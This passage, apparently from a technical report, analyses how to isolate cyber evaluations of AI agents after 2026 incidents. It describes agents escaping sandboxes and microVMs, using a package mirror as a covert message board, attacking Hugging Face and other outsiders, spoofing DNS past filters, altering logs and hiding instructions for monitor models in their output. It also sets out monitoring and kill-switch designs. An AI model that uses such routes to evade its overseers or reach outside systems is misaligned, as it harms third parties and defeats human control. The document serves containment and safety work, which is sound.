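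A shared commercial cloud therefore can't provide an air gap in NIST's sense. Providers sell disconnected products that can provide one, but those lack much of the sharing and elasticity that made renting attractive.

### The link to the model

AI tests have a further problem, because the language model usually runs on its developer's machines, far from the sandbox. The model needs the result of each command before it can choose the next one. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions before it found the real company. If a person needed five minutes to carry each result to the model and bring back a command, those actions would take about 150 hours. The link therefore has to be automatic, which breaks NIST's second condition.

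OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, written before the incidents, calls "airgap" an underspecified term that hides the compromises involved in "inherently connected systems like AI services". OpenAI preferred flexible network isolation that would let AI systems work offline.

Anthropic accepts one connection, to the model's API, as long as the API keys stay outside the test environment. These keys are unusually valuable because they can give access to a model with its misuse filters turned off. An agent that copied a key and later got online could start more copies of the model outside the evaluator's control, or leave the key where a stranger could find it.

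If the controller runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox needs no outgoing connection. But the controller has a connection to the outside, and it reads whatever the agent's machine returns. If the controller has a flaw in how it handles those results, an agent might take it over and use its connection. The evaluator can reduce this risk by having the controller treat results as plain text and by using a separate firewall to restrict the controller to the API.

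The alternative is to move the model's weights into the air-gapped environment and run it there. The weights are the files of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without its filters. A developer can't revoke a stolen copy the way it can cancel a stolen key within minutes. Sending the weights to outside evaluators also creates more places to guard, at a time when Anthropic has been reducing the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold them.

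The Decoder describes earlier proposals by OpenAI to keep model weights encrypted until they are loaded onto a processor, and to let only authorised processors decrypt them. An evaluator could then host a model without being able to copy it in a usable form. Google has offered its Gemini models on disconnected hardware since 2025, so at least one developer will place its weights inside a customer's air gap. Cyber evaluations are harder than most because they put an agent skilled at breaking into computers on the same site as the weights. The machines that run the model should have their own network, connected to the sandboxes only through the controller.

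An evaluator can run a model with public weights on its own machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack, and could test it in a laboratory with no outside link. For a model with secret weights, the easiest place to build a complete air gap is the developer's own data centre. An independent evaluator would then depend on the developer for access and equipment, and might have to show the developer the test tasks.

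### Carrying software in and results out

Even an isolated laboratory has to bring in software and task files and send out scores and logs. The traditional method is reviewed transfer, in which a person downloads the software on a connected computer, checks that it came from the right publisher, scans it and carries it across on clean media. Someone also checks that the results contain only what they should before carrying them out.

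A one-way link is faster than carrying data by hand. In the usual design, one side has only a light transmitter and the other only a receiver, so no software fault can send data backwards. A strict reading of NIST's definition of an air gap would rule out this link, because it connects the two sides physically and transfers data automatically. For a test, though, an outgoing one-way link for logs may be safer than a USB stick that staff carry back and forth, because nothing outside can use the link to send data back to the agent.

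If evaluators install one link in each direction and a computer outside automatically answers what it receives, the two links together work as an ordinary two-way connection. An agent could put a request in its log and get the reply with the next delivery of packages. Requiring a person to approve each delivery breaks this automatic loop.

Mistakes in transferring data across an air gap can defeat it. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, was probably carried on USB drives to computers without internet access. The package mirror at OpenAI was also a transfer path, and it stayed connected on both sides while the agents worked.

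The results need as much care as the software, because the agent has written part of them. Evaluators increasingly use language models to read long transcripts. An agent can hide instructions to another model in its output, as Mythos 5 did in a bug report during AISI's test. If the model reading the transcript has tools and an internet connection, hidden instructions may lead it to act outside the air gap, so it should have neither.

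### Should cyber tests go online?

Security companies have isolated dangerous software from the internet for a generation. After the incidents, some specialists began to question whether isolation still works for AI agents, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted by Claims Journal as *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

Dan Lahav, who runs Irregular, argues that a benchmark has to come "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". He and others suggest that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Irregular has an interest in how people see this question, because its business is testing models and its own mistakes let several of them out. The argument is still serious, because real attackers look up new flaws, download tools and search for careless victims. If an offline test misses those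 abilities, a developer may release a model with safeguards that are too weak, which would also harm third parties.

AISI acted on the same reasoning in July and still permits live access when staff can justify it. Federico Charosky of the security firm Quorum Cyber is more resigned. He told Bloomberg that models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not, and the damage is done." His description of the summer is fair, but past accidents are a poor reason to run the next test online.

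Anthropic is the clearest supporter of isolation. It ended live access in its internal evaluations in October, only partly because of hacking tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use.

Kurfürst (2026) notes in *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu*, citing TechCrunch, that until recently people at AI laboratories called cutting development off from the internet almost unworkable. OpenAI has since done it for its most advanced training. The work was expensive, but the objection that isolation is unworkable is now much weaker, at least for companies with OpenAI's resources.

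Nobody yet knows how much online testing harms outsiders. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told Bloomberg there may be victims "we might not know about". In Australia, for example, the authorities learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had got around restrictions on a portal for Medicare statistics in June. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent accessed individual patients' records.

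Realism is a good reason to improve the test environment, but a much weaker reason to include people who haven't agreed to take part. Supporters of online tests would have to show that an evaluator can stop an agent before it harms a stranger, but AISI's staff took three days to notice what their agent was doing.

### OpenAI's pause and its ban on live internet

In August, OpenAI had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened and tested its research environments. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

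The second pause followed the DNS failure of 20 September, when a gap in a network filter gave a research model limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the affected run and later extended the halt to all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with tools. IANS reports that before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack the system again to look for others. The model involved will not resume training, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI planned to start a fresh run with improvements to alignment. The pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after the failure.

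On 23 October, OpenAI gave three reasons for removing live internet access from all its frontier training: the state of alignment research, the limits of its monitoring and the internet's poor security. The last matters for third parties because a capable agent can easily harm a badly protected website. Constantin reports that the ban will stay until better safeguards exist.

OpenAI had first set teams of its strongest models to attack the new environment. Some of them chained several flaws to escape from microVMs. That goes further than the escapes earlier in the year, which people directed. OpenAI says the agents found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

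The agents' signalling through shared hardware is less alarming than it sounds because, according to an article on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, OpenAI had given the agents hints about the method in most of those trials.

The new environment keeps agents offline but has no air gap. It still has some outside connections and relies on firewalls and virtual machines to keep the agents away from them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes sandboxes as the main safeguard during research. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This rule implies that OpenAI does not completely trust the isolation.

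The ban covers OpenAI's own training. OpenAI promised in August to review how it assesses outside evaluators' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.

### What an offline test can measure

| Ability | Can an offline test measure it? | What the test lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in software the evaluator supplies | Yes | Very little, if the agent has the tools it needs |
| Escaping from a container or virtual machine | Yes | Nothing important |
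| Moving through a company's network | Mostly | Real staff, active defenders and years of accumulated mistakes |
| Using newly published flaws | Up to the date of the stored material | Later security news and attack code |
| Finding weak targets and leaked keys | Only with examples the evaluator has planted | The number and variety on the real internet |
| Deceiving people | Only with volunteers or simulated people | Strangers who don't expect a test |

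The abilities at the top of the table depend mostly on the agent and the software it is working with. With stored web pages and imitation services, an offline test can also cover some of the abilities further down. Evaluators can also use a method from ordinary security testing and have the agent attack the network of a company that has agreed to it. This requires a connection to that company but not to the rest of the internet.

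Finding targets is harder to simulate. The evaluator decides how many weak sites and leaked keys to plant, and that number largely determines how often the agent succeeds. The test shows whether an agent can recognise and use a leaked key, but not how many it would find online in a day.

A realistic test of deception requires people who don't know that it is under way. Volunteers can agree in advance to receive a deceptive message at some unknown time over several months, which preserves some of the surprise. The maintainers whom Mythos 5 emailed had not agreed to take part in any test.

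An offline success is also more informative than an offline failure. An agent that breaks into a realistic network without the internet could probably do at least as well with it, so the developer can strengthen its safeguards straight away. An agent that fails may only have lacked a tool or a recent piece of news. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, and it extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools without waiting to be certain. For models that strong, a live test would add little to the decision about safeguards. It would help more when a weaker model fails offline and the developer wants to know whether lighter safeguards are enough.

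## How can a boundary be checked before a test and watched during it?

Agents attacked outside systems from Irregular's test network as early as January, but neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew until late July that the network was open to the internet. Anthropic writes that carefully checking every path to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the mistake sooner. By the end of August, it had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a list of practices, the fullest published of its kind.

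### Connections that must fail

Under Anthropic's practices, the evaluator verifies before every evaluation that the sandbox can contact only the model's API. The simplest way is to try forbidden connections and confirm that they fail. At Irregular, a single attempt from the agent's container would have revealed the open connection in the Opus 4.7 exercise, but not the ones that ran through target machines. The evaluator must therefore also try forbidden connections from the targets, the hosts and the supporting services.

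Attempts to connect out of the sandbox should include name lookups and the cloud's built-in services as well as websites. A machine outside the sandbox should listen for anything that arrives, because a message can get out even if no reply comes back. The evaluator should also try one permitted connection. If that fails too, the testing tool is probably broken, and the other failures don't show that the boundary works.

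Even a working tool tests only the connections someone thought to try. According to OpenAI, three attempts to reach outside addresses through its rebuilt mirror failed on 6 July. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet through it.

Automated analysis can find paths that nobody thought to try. A program reads the firewall rules, routes and permissions, then follows every chain of permitted connections. Doing this by hand is slow and error-prone. The large cloud providers offer tools for parts of this work. The analysis covers only what the rules allow, so it can't predict software flaws. It could have shown OpenAI that its mirror was connected on both sides, but somebody would still have had to decide that this was too dangerous.

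Both checks are useful only if the evaluator repeats them, because several small changes over a few days can open a gap that no single change would open alone. OpenAI is adding automated probers that regularly test whether its controls still work. Contractors have little time for manual checks; Irregular, for example, usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Anthropic blamed the open network partly on a misunderstanding between the two companies, so a developer should also run its own connection test before handing over a model.

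A written safety argument doesn't replace these checks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring a safety case, a structured safety document, for any frontier reinforcement learning run to continue. The run whose model had got online eight days earlier already had one, but that safety case assumed the model could not reach the internet.

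### Letting the model search for weaknesses

Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model under test search the sandbox for weaknesses before the test begins. The model first analyses the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the search closely, and it runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The second sandbox should use different isolation software, because otherwise the same flaw could open both.

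A short search can miss vulnerabilities that a longer one would find. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to GitHub. Earlier models had given up, and a search that stopped after half an hour would have missed the vulnerability.

Even if 300 independent escape attempts all fail, the chance of escape per attempt could still be about 1%, because at that rate all 300 would fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An evaluation with 1,000 runs would then have about ten escapes. The real number would probably be lower, because agents in the search are told to escape and most agents in an evaluation have no such goal. But one agent's escape can help others escape if the agents share what they find, as they did at OpenAI.

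In October, OpenAI's strongest models found ways out of hardened virtual machines in a search of this kind. Evaluators need to repeat the search for each new model, since a stronger one may find flaws that earlier models missed. They also need their own record of the model's actions, because a model might not report everything it finds.

### Solvable tasks and unused names

The best way to prove that a task can be solved inside the sandbox is to solve it there, with the same tools and permissions as the agent. This is easy if the evaluator planted the flaw, but it may be impossible for tasks built from real vulnerabilities, such as the ExploitGym tasks that none of OpenAI's models has solved. Dropping these unsolved tasks might remove the ones on which a stronger model would first stand out, but they also helped drive OpenAI's agents to the message board. Evaluators could keep such tasks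 but run them separately, with shorter time limits and closer supervision.

A solvable task can also become impossible during the run, as happened when two agents at Irregular lost their targets. The evaluator can have a program check every few minutes that the target still responds and end the run if it doesn't. The evaluator also needs to test the agent's command for giving up, because it was broken in one of those runs. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and that an agent can solve them by the intended route.

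Irregular checked its fictional company's name once and missed a real domain. It now says evaluators need to check names before each run, because people register new domains all the time. Looking for exact matches isn't enough, because one model moved on to a website with a somewhat similar name and found publicly posted login credentials.

The check should also cover package names, email addresses and anything else an agent might look up or register. For websites, an evaluator can use a domain ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register a domain under it. An agent may recognise the ending and conclude that the exercise is artificial. Buying an ordinary domain is more realistic and costs little, although a similar name may still belong to someone else.

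### Why a written scope is different from a claim

Anthropic's practices require every prompt to list the permitted targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. Evaluators should phrase these limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and avoid claims such as "You do not have internet access".

An instruction to stay within set limits is safer than a claim about the environment, which can be false, as it was at Irregular. An agent that believes a false claim may mistake real systems for simulated ones. The instruction applies whether the network is open or closed, and it doesn't give the agent a reason to doubt that the outside world is real. The prompt should also say what to do if the task seems impossible within the limits, ideally to stop and report.

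AISI, whose prompt set no rules for the open internet, says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed them.

But an instruction, like a claim, doesn't block a connection. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes took the harmful step right after a reminder of its permitted targets. A firewall rule works even if the model loses track of the prompt or concludes that it doesn't apply.

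Anthropic wants a monitor to compare the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic with the written scope during the run. If the run goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a human and end the exercise.

### Who noticed, and how quickly

The table compares incidents for which the main dates are public.

| Incident | First outside activity | First alert | Time to stop | Who noticed |
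|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original mirror | 26 May | Late May, with further alerts on 27 June and 5 July | At least five weeks from the first warning until the mirror went offline | An internal team, then security monitoring |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 8 July | 19 July at OpenAI | 5 hours 34 minutes from OpenAI's alert until staff began stopping runs | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI's security monitoring |
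| First three Anthropic incidents at Irregular | April | None known during the runs | The runs had already ended | Anthropic, in its review of 23 and 24 July |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | None known during the run | The run had already ended | Anthropic, in a wider search in August |
| AISI's cyber ranges | 25 July | 28 July | Within an hour of the alert | AISI's general security monitoring |
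| OpenAI's DNS failure | 20 September | 20 September | About two and a half hours after staff began looking | OpenAI's monitoring |

In every case, the agents had reached outside systems before anyone stopped them. AISI responded fastest once alerted. Its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and isolated the machines. But the alert came late because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation itself.

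On 27 June, a security tool at OpenAI detected a port sweep, a search for services that accept connections, inside the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package mirror as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. The agents had gained administrator access to the mirror on 26 June, but the first confirmed run of their own code on it was on 29 June. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might have prevented that.

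The second alert came on 5 July, and this time responders took the mirror offline. The leaders of the response did not know how significant the message board was, even though other staff had identified it eight days earlier. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents soon regained internet access.

Cyber evaluations are hard to monitor because the agents are supposed to attack. Irregular says existing tools flag most of the legitimate attacks too. Suppose an agent attacks an outsider in one run in 10,000, the upper limit of Irregular's reported rate, and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. Reviewers would then get about 100 false alarms for every real one, and they could easily start treating alarms as routine.

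Closing the network also improves monitoring, because alarms at the boundary are much easier to interpret. If a sandbox is supposed to have no internet access, any successful outside connection means the boundary has failed, whatever the agent was trying to do. On an open network, opening an account or sending an email may be innocent, so a monitor has to judge the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI reached the same conclusion about long-running models in general.

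### Stopping a run automatically

On 19 July, OpenAI's first alert came at 12:03 UTC. Agents read stored secrets at 14:43, gained root on a host machine at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. If the first alert had stopped the runs, OpenAI could have avoided much of the damage to its own systems.

Anthropic's new classifier looks for attempts to escape or aggressively probe the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. During training, a model might learn to evade a monitor like this, so Anthropic uses a modified version there. The classifier can still miss an attempt, especially one that looks like part of the exercise.

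OpenAI uses several stages of monitoring. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which review the reasoning and the sequence of actions. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

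OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the system already knowing how the attack had unfolded. Outside testers have found gaps in such monitoring.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also halts the output if the system itself fails, so an accidental failure is safe but could interrupt legitimate work.

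The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. If each of those steps takes half an hour, stopping a test could still take about an hour, roughly the time in which the malicious package on PyPI did its damage. Clear violations therefore need an automatic stop that doesn't wait for a human decision, like the one 日本時事新聞 reports for OpenAI's training jobs.

Stopping the model also doesn't stop software it has already left elsewhere. A script the agents installed on Hugging Face's servers checked for new commands every five seconds. A published package can keep spreading without further commands. The evaluator has to isolate the test machines, as AISI did, and ask the owners of outside systems to remove whatever the agent left there.

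### Once a boundary has failed

The evaluator should save the evidence before repairing anything, because a rebuild can erase the only record of what the agents did. OpenAI preserved the mirror's storage when it took the mirror offline on 5 July. The evaluator should also keep the logs where the agents can't change them. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, although none of the attempts it observed affected the records its graders and monitors used.

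The next step is to trace the outside traffic to the run that sent it. This is hard when many runs share a credential and a mirror, because their requests all appear to come from the same place. OpenAI connected its 19 July alert to ExploitGym only later. Giving each run its own credentials makes tracing easier. So does recording which outside addresses each run contacted and when, and that record also shows whom to warn.

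Outsiders usually can't trace an agent themselves. The person who publicly warned about the malware in AISI's test (timeline reproduced by Willison, 2026) was dealing with invented identities and had no obvious way to alert AISI. An evaluator that allows internet access should at least tell its cloud provider whom to contact about complaints.

Victims waited between several days and several months to hear from the people running the tests. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials on 20 July, nine days after agents first extracted secrets from its production servers. By then Hugging Face had already discovered the attack on its own. JFrog learned of the first administrator-access flaw on 6 July, ten days after agents exploited it. AISI notified GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August, so GitHub waited at most ten days from the first unsanctioned action.

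The victims of the Irregular incidents waited much longer to be warned. Anthropic identified the first three incidents by 24 July and sent notifications on 27 July, after a weekend. The earliest of these dated from April, so at least one victim had gone twelve weeks without a warning. The owner of the machine attacked in January can't have heard from Anthropic before August, at least six months after the attack.

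Most of these delays came from slow detection. Anthropic sent the notifications three days after it found the incidents, but even three days is a long time if an agent has left working credentials where others can find them. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July. If an evaluator can't find the owner of a machine, the cloud provider hosting it may be able to pass on a warning.

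A warning should name the credentials the agent took, because usually only their owner or the service that accepts them can cancel them. The evaluator can cancel its own credentials immediately, as OpenAI did on 5 July.

The evaluator also has to clean up what the agents left behind. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. AISI worked with GitHub to remove material that AISI's agents had left and to notify the users those agents had contacted. Public copies of stolen keys are the most urgent to remove, but the evaluator should first save a private copy as evidence, because without it nobody may be able to work out whose keys they were.

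## Which isolation design suits which test?

An evaluator has to choose a host, a provider, a credential policy and a network together, because a gap in one can undo the others. Five complete designs cover most of what evaluators can build:

- Shared containers: each run gets a container on a cluster that also does other work. Tools come from a package mirror with internet access.
- Shared microVMs: the cluster and the mirror are the same, but each run gets its own microVM.
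- Separate account: each run gets a new virtual machine in a cloud account that does nothing else. The machines have preloaded packages, no cloud role and no route to the internet, and a controller outside sends commands in.
- Dedicated hosts: the same as the separate account, but on physical servers that no other customer uses.
- Disconnected facility: the evaluator owns the machines, nothing links them to outside networks, and the model runs on site.

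The ratings below are judgements about how well each design protects third parties if the evaluator builds it correctly.

| | Shared containers | Shared microVMs | Separate account | Dedicated hosts | Disconnected facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Weak | Good | Good | Strong | Strong |
| Provider | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Strong |
| Credentials | Weak | Fair | Good | Good | Strong |
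| Network | Weak | Weak | Good | Good | Strong |
| Cost | Lowest | Low | Moderate | High | Highest |
| Scale | Very large | Very large | Large | Medium | Fixed |
| Realism | Fair | Good | Good | Good | Fair |

Containers rate "weak" at protecting the host because a single kernel flaw or configuration mistake can expose the whole machine. Virtual machines are much better, but hypervisor flaws turned up too often in 2026 to rate them "strong". *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine "is not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". Dedicated hosts rate higher only because an agent that breaks through the hypervisor ends up among the evaluator's own machines instead of next to another customer's.

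Both cluster designs rate fair on the provider's shared services. A working cluster usually depends on managed storage and databases that the sandboxes can reach, and swapping containers for microVMs doesn't change that. Sandboxes in a separate account need none of these services, although the evaluator still has to block the ones the cloud adds automatically. Dedicated hosts have the same services around them and get the same rating. A disconnected facility has no provider and therefore no shared provider services.

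Credentials are least protected in shared containers, because one container may be able to take its neighbours' roles. MicroVMs separate the roles better, but the runs still log in to a common mirror. A separate account contains no role for the agent to steal and none of the evaluator's other work. It is rated only "good" because anyone with the right identity can still change the account through the control plane. In a disconnected facility, the agent cannot use a stolen cloud key.

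A test of a Firecracker microVM sandbox from Perplexity, an AI search company, shows why the network needs its own rating. According to Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Isolating, Automating, Observing, and Evaluating Agentic Systems* (2026), testers tried nine leading models against the sandbox in 54 runs. No model escaped from its virtual machine, but four models got past the network restrictions, in 11 runs, by falsifying name lookups and exploiting addresses that many websites share. Perplexity has since made its gateway check that the name and address match. The test is weak evidence about the virtual machine, because 54 runs without an escape would not be surprising even if the true escape rate were 5%. It is good evidence that capable agents in a microVM often get past a weak network filter.

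The separate account costs more than the cluster designs because each run reserves a whole machine for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for its model to respond. With dedicated hosts, the evaluator pays for entire servers whether or not the runs fill them. Virtual machines are more realistic than containers for many tasks because they can run Windows or whatever kernel the agent has to attack. In the designs without internet, the agent can't reach current material. A disconnected facility is the most limited because its security news is only as recent as the last delivery.

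### The 2026 incidents under other designs

Nobody has rerun the incidents with different controls, so every entry in the next table is a judgement based on the public accounts. The Meta case is left out because too little about it is public.

| Incident | Single control that would probably have stopped it | Control that would have made no difference | Cheapest design that would probably have held |
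|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | A package mirror without internet access | MicroVMs for the agents | Separate account |
| Breakout into OpenAI's research cluster, 19 July | No shared mirror | MicroVMs for the agents alone | Separate account |
| Attacks on the shared domain at Irregular | No internet route from the sandbox | Dedicated hosts | Separate account |
| Malicious package on PyPI | No internet route from any machine in the exercise | A search for existing packages with that name | Separate account |
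| Two lost targets at Irregular | The same network rules for targets as for agents | A connection test from the agent's container only | Separate account, if its rules cover the targets |
| AISI's cyber ranges | A proxy that allows downloads only | Stronger virtual machines | Separate account |
| OpenAI's DNS failure | A lookup server that forwards nothing | Dedicated hosts | Separate account, with its built-in DNS closed |

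The separate account would probably have contained the agent every time, and the two more expensive designs would have added nothing. ComplexDiscovery warns against confusing an agent that acts outside its scope with one that escapes its sandbox. The distinction matters when deciding which isolation to pay for, because a better hypervisor helps only against escapes.

*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) cites security experts who say air-gapped environments may be essential for the strongest models, because OpenAI's agents got past ordinary network restrictions. The incident doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The restrictions the agents defeated included an internet-connected mirror, and a closed network without one would probably have been enough.

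A better argument for the expensive designs is that once evaluators close off the network, a persistent agent will try other ways out. The agents of 2026 took the easiest way out they could find, so a table of their escapes is bound to make the network look like the whole problem. OpenAI's strongest models have already escaped from microVMs when told to try.

### The arithmetic of layers

Anthropic says it relied mostly on one layer of isolation, the environment's own setup, in the tests that went wrong at Irregular. Adding a second layer is the obvious remedy, but how much it helps depends on why layers fail.

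Suppose the host boundary and the network boundary each fail once in 1,000 runs. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same run once in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Some failures have a common cause, however. One administrator may make the same mistake in both layers, or both may trust the same service. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from causes that break both, the chance of a joint failure is

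0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000 runs. That is a hundred times worse, and the common causes account for more than 99% of it.

The chance of at least one joint failure over n runs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the chance in a single run.

| Number of runs | Independent failures | A tenth share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10% | Almost certain |

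Adding a third layer leaves the risk at about one in 10,000 if the same causes break it too. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause roughly halves the risk. An evaluator therefore gains more from two layers with different software and administrators than from three layers of the same make.

Even the pessimistic column assumes that isolation fails independently in each run, which isn't true of a lasting misconfiguration. If somebody leaves the network open while building the environment, it stays open in every run until somebody notices, so a rate like "fails once in 1,000 runs" doesn't apply. Thousands of runs without an incident don't show that the network is closed, because most agents may never try to use it.

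In that case, the risk depends on how many runs happen before someone finds the gap, so frequent simple checks can reduce it as much as another layer can. Irregular puts its incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 simulations. Suppose that limit is also the chance that an agent with an open connection attacks an outsider in any one run, although the real figure could well be higher. If the gap lasts for 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one attack is again 63%. If the evaluator tests the connections after every 100 runs and stops when one is open, the chance falls to about 1%.

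An unpatched software flaw can last in the same way, especially if agents tell each other about it.

### Matching the design to the test

The choice of isolation design depends mainly on how capable the agent is, whether its safeguards are off, whether it needs the live internet and how many runs the test requires.

| Test | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| A weak model, or harmless tasks with the filters on | Shared containers |
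| A capable model with the filters on, in very many runs | Shared microVMs, after cutting the mirror off from the internet |
| A cyber evaluation with the filters off, in up to a few thousand runs | Separate account |
| The strongest unreleased models with the filters off, or any task that consists of escaping | Dedicated hosts |
| Attacks on hypervisors or on cloud software itself | Disconnected facility |
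| A test that can't do without the live internet | Separate account with a download-only proxy, few runs and constant supervision |

A model's ability is hard to use as a criterion before the test, because the test exists to measure it. An evaluator can get an early estimate from SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces as the first benchmark to measure container breakouts systematically. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* puts the number of scenarios at 18, involving the software that manages containers, the runtime and the kernel. A model that solves them needs stronger isolation than a container. The public version contains only known kinds of vulnerability, so a model that fails might still find a new kind. It is safer to assume that a new model is more capable than the last one, start with a strict design and relax it if the results allow.

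Filters can justify a lighter isolation design because they stop most attacks before the first action. But a test meant to get around the filters may succeed, so the evaluator should choose the design for that test as if the filters were off.

For tests that need live internet access, in the bottom row of the table, a stronger host doesn't make strangers any safer, so the evaluator has to rely on the proxy and on people who can stop the run. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its July incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most evaluations around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs its tests. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security authority, supported the work.

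The number of runs can move a test up or down a row. To keep the chance of a joint failure at 1%, an evaluator with 100 runs needs layers that fail together no more than once in 10,000 runs. A developer with a million runs needs layers that fail together no more than once in 100 million runs, a rate nobody can demonstrate by testing. Very large programmes therefore have to limit what a failure can reach, for example by splitting the runs among many accounts that share nothing.

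Tests of attacks on hypervisors also belong in a disconnected facility, because a successful agent would hold a working attack on software that protects every customer of a cloud. A dedicated host runs the same software, so using one would not remove this risk. The large providers also generally forbid customers to attack their infrastructure.

### How this compares with published guidance

AISI's sandboxing toolkit is the closest published equivalent. It offers Docker Compose for getting started with containers, a Kubernetes plugin for larger and more complex environments, and, for high-risk evaluations, a plugin for Proxmox, a system for running virtual machines. This order matches the ratings above with respect to the host.

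AISI's protocol treats host and network isolation separately, so an evaluator can be strict on one and lenient on the other. AISI's July test isolated the agents in virtual machines but gave them an open internet connection. For cyber evaluations with the filters off, the incidents suggest prioritising network isolation and then putting the remaining resources into host isolation.

According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October published the most detailed federal guidance so far on sandboxes for AI tests. The voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean highly capable AI. The agencies recommend using single-use infrastructure where possible, limiting communication between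 agents to intended channels, and enforcing a strict allowlist, with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. They also tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

The separate account fits this advice well because each run gets a new machine, which the evaluator deletes afterwards. But an allowlist is looser than having no route. The agencies give one list of practices for everyone who trains or evaluates highly capable agents on long tasks, and leave the evaluator to decide how much isolation a particular test needs.

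The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). The guidance covers tests in which agents have tools, credentials or network access, or in which the evaluator has reduced the model's safeguards. The directorate advises evaluators to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its access, to issue short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and to rehearse emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. This is consistent with what Anthropic found when it replayed the Mythos 5 run.

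Industry has published less. As of September, the *Publications* list of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, included a June brief on security practices for AI agents but no title about containing cyber evaluations. Irregular has promised a white paper on the subject, and OpenAI plans to take part in it. Anthropic's practices for its partners are more specific than either, but they set one default, a hardened sandbox with no internet, with exceptions decided case by case.

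A graded set of isolation designs, matched to the agent's ability, could follow the structure of a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting AI developers' research secrets. The report defines five security levels and pairs them with five levels of attacker capability. It deals with outsiders breaking in rather than an agent getting out, but both cases require estimating what protection would probably be enough against an opponent of a given capability. A version for evaluations would put the agent in the attacker's place and add the number of runs, because an agent can make thousands of attempts in an afternoon.

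### What about small evaluators?

Strict designs could shut out small independent evaluators, who have neither their own data centre nor an overnight security team. That would also harm third parties, because independent evaluators can find dangers that a developer has missed or would prefer not to publish. The US agencies encourage developers to work with them.

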